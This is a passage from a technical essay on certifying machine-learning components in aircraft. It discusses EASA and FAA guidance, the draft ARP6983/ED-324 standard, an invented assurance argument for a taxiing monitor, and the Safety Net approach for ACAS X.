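As of September 2026, EASA had published guidance and proposals on AI but was still developing the rules. In its main guidance, a concept paper whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024, EASA asks for learning assurance, which means evidence at every stage from collecting data to installing the trained model. Developers must give measurable limits on how the model will perform on new inputs. They must also verify the model against its requirements after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

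Separately, explainability requires that users, organisations and authorities have enough information to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and EASA wants the level of explanation to suit the situation. A readable surface could help with this. But a fidelity score on random inputs doesn't show whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, or how that evidence connects to the safety assessment, and EASA suggests that authorities ask about both.

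Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as calling black-box systems "unsuitable" if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A surface that approximates the classifier might not answer that objection, since the classifier's processing remains as opaque as before.

In June 2026, EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human may be present. Formal rulemaking had already begun with a proposal on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first part of a two-stage proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving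 toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

The FAA has chosen a more gradual approach. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that stop learning before they enter service, because those regulations set out what a system must achieve and not how to build it, but it considers the existing software guidance inadequate for such models. The FAA works out with each company what evidence is needed, in project-specific papers, rather than prescribing one type for all AI. It wants the industry to gain experience with low-risk functions first.

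Two FAA reports from 2026 show that much about certifying AI remains unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses several methods, including run-time assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. In the other report, Paul, Prince and colleagues try out a form of safety argument for a runway system and state that the report isn't FAA policy.

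The industry's joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, and the first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft that the slides describe covers only supervised models that don't change in service. It also excludes components at aviation's two most critical design assurance levels. These levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The highest level the draft covers is C, where a failure would have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects.

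This limit gives manufacturers a reason to use a simple surface as a monitor. If an independent monitor catches the classifier's dangerous errors, a manufacturer may be able to justify level C for the classifier even though the whole function needs a higher level. An authority might object that the surface is also a learned model, since a program fitted it to data. The manufacturer's best answer would be a written requirement with a physical reason for every number, as in the taxiing example.

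Neither EASA's September paper nor the committee's slides mention surrogate models, so they neither accept them as evidence nor rule them out. The FAA's approach leaves the question to each project. None of these documents describes an approval that relied on an approximated decision boundary. An unpublished precedent could exist, because project-specific agreements don't have to be public, but a manufacturer should be ready to make the case without one.

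### An assurance argument for one monitor

An assurance argument breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In an invented example, a classifier uses camera pictures to decide whether a taxiing aircraft is safe, and a monitor checks the classifier using the rule c + 4s ≤ 12, with c and s taken from a navigation receiver. The manufacturer claims that when the aircraft is about to run off the right side, the monitor detects the danger at least 99.9% of the time and hands over early enough for the fallback to recover.

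| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Gap | If engineers tested the rule only against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule flags at least 99.9% of dangerous drifts | It flagged all 2,995 independent simulated excursions | The simulator and its mix of conditions match real taxiing | Few comparisons with a real aircraft | **Breaks** |
| The handover comes early enough | The fallback recovered from every tested point on the surface | Brakes and steering respond as they do in the simulator | No tests on ice | **Breaks** |
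| c and s are accurate | The receiver's errors stayed within limits in trials | Faults in the camera don't affect the receiver | Loss of signal near large buildings | Holds |
| The monitor detects conditions outside its operating domain | It rejected every such test input | The stated domain lists every condition that matters | Conditions that nobody thought of | Holds |
| The software applies the rule as written | Code review and requirements-based tests | The processor works correctly | Rare hardware faults | Holds |

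The first claim fails because the classifier may have missed some of the dangers. Suppose it recognises 9,800 of 10,000 real excursions. A rule that copies it perfectly would pass any test based on the classifier's labels but miss the other 200 excursions, which is 2% of the total and 20 times the rate the manufacturer claimed. A larger test using the classifier's labels would only make the manufacturer more confident in the wrong rate.

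The second claim fails because the classifier's label doesn't show whether the fallback can still recover, so an approximation that matches the classifier may still hand over too late. The last three claims are about the receiver, the domain check and the software, so they don't depend on how the surface was tested, but they aren't enough without the first two.

### Safety Nets: correcting the network from a list

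In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center combine a network with a table of the inputs it gets wrong. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network. They apply it to ACAS X, whose designers used an optimisation method to calculate the best advice for each combination of conditions. The resulting tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory even in reduced form, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A network can store roughly the same advice in much less space, but it sometimes gives the wrong advice.

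A Safety Net fixes those errors as follows:

1. Take the original table as the specification, so that the right advisory for every listed input is known.
2. Train a network on the whole table. There is no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise the table and not to generalise from a sample.
3. Run the network on every input in the table. Store each input that it gets wrong, along with the right advisory, in a smaller table of corrections.
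4. In flight, round the current conditions to the nearest listed input. If that input is in the table of corrections, use the stored advisory. Otherwise use the network's.

The combined system then agrees with the original table on every listed input. A poor network only makes the table of corrections longer.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. VCAS, mentioned earlier with preimages, advises on climbs and descents, and HCAS advises on turns.

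| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so speed isn't a problem, although these times come from a powerful workstation, not avionics hardware. The percentages work out to about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS, so corrections take up nearly all of the VCAS total.

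The team also compared network designs. Networks with ReLU units needed fewer corrections than those with two alternatives, probably because the advice stays constant over large regions and then changes abruptly. Three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 units each worked best. Networks trained to pick the best advisory did better than networks trained to reproduce the scores of all the advisories. These choices affect the system's size but not its correctness on the listed inputs.

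### Is the Safety Net worth its network?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, which gives a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. That comparison is generous, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. A plain array that stores the right advisory for every listed input, at one byte each, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both arrays are smaller than the Safety Nets, just as correct, and contain no network to certify.

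The team estimates that more compact storage could reduce the Safety Net's VCAS total to about 20 MiB. But VCAS has only nine advisories, so the plain array could store two per byte and shrink to about 17 MiB.

The network could be worthwhile for the full ACAS X, where a plain array would be too large. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs at a similar spacing. If the system still had 40 parts and the networks still got 0.35% of inputs wrong, there would be 168 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, which is the team's figure for compact HCAS entries, the corrections would take up about 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of the flight computer. To fit, the networks would have to be considerably more accurate than they are on the small problem. The team says that its sizes don't predict those of a production system.

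### What happens between the listed inputs

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, while real aircraft move continuously. HCAS lists bearings in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 48,000 feet, that is about 3,800 feet to one side. The original tables avoid this rounding by interpolating the scores between neighbouring inputs. The Safety Net can't do this because it stores only the best advisory, not the scores.

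Rounding gives the same advisory as interpolating the scores when all the surrounding listed inputs have the same best advisory. The two methods can disagree only along the decision boundaries, where neighbouring inputs have different advisories. An engineer could look for the worst cases there by comparing the Safety Net with the interpolated table at points between the listed inputs.

Damour and colleagues' earlier version, introduced in 2021, did cover the space between the inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, it divided the conditions into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network's advice throughout each one. Any box that failed the check went into the table of corrections. But the proof applied only to a single time to closest approach, zero seconds, and to fixed speeds for both aircraft. Its networks were also larger, at 122 MB or more.

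The Safety Net fits some of EASA's objectives unusually well. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a network will perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that this difference is zero, because there are no new inputs after rounding. They also argue that checking every input against the table satisfies the objectives on verifying a model against its requirements. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective on new inputs into a prediction and a later check, and the authors expect the Safety Net to meet only the check. This is their own reading of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA.

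The approach needs a finite list of inputs and a trusted answer for each. Nobody could list and label every picture a camera might take, so the approach doesn't suit camera-based classifiers. For a system that already has a complete table, an exact copy is safer than a surface that simplifies its boundaries. But an exact copy repeats any bad advice in the table, and it doesn't give the pilot the reason for an advisory.

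### Safety belongs to the whole system

Christensen and colleagues assume that the two aircraft in an encounter do not coordinate. If both carry a Safety Net, each could follow its table exactly and still climb into the other's path. Testing a single Safety Net would not reveal this hazard. The remedy is for the aircraft to exchange their intended maneuvers, which has to happen outside the network.

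Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, therefore consider it not enough to analyse a model in isolation. Their example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft onto the runway centreline after touchdown. Networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from cameras on the nose and both wings, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. For the research, the team assigned the system to level A, two levels above the draft standard's limit. They assessed failures separately for the whole system, the part that detects the runway and the network inside that part. They also wrote a requirement for the flight management system, which receives the network's output.

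The team builds its safety argument on three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving unconventional software:

- **Intent:** the stated requirements describe what the system really needs to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

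A surface that engineers have tested only against a classifier could have correctness without intent. If its stated requirement is to match the classifier, perfect fidelity satisfies that requirement. But the aircraft needs to stay on the runway, and fidelity provides no evidence that matching the classifier will keep it there.

The taxiing monitor also shows how components that each work as specified can fail in combination. Suppose the aircraft drifts right, the monitor hands over, and the fallback steers left. The pilot has noticed the same drift and steers left too, so the aircraft crosses the centreline and heads for the opposite edge. The monitor raises no further alarm because c is now negative and, under the rule c + 4s ≤ 12, the aircraft counts as safer the farther left it goes. A matching rule for the left edge would solve part of this problem, but someone also has to decide who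 is in control after a handover. EASA similarly warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks for a workable human role with training, alerts and a way to override the system.
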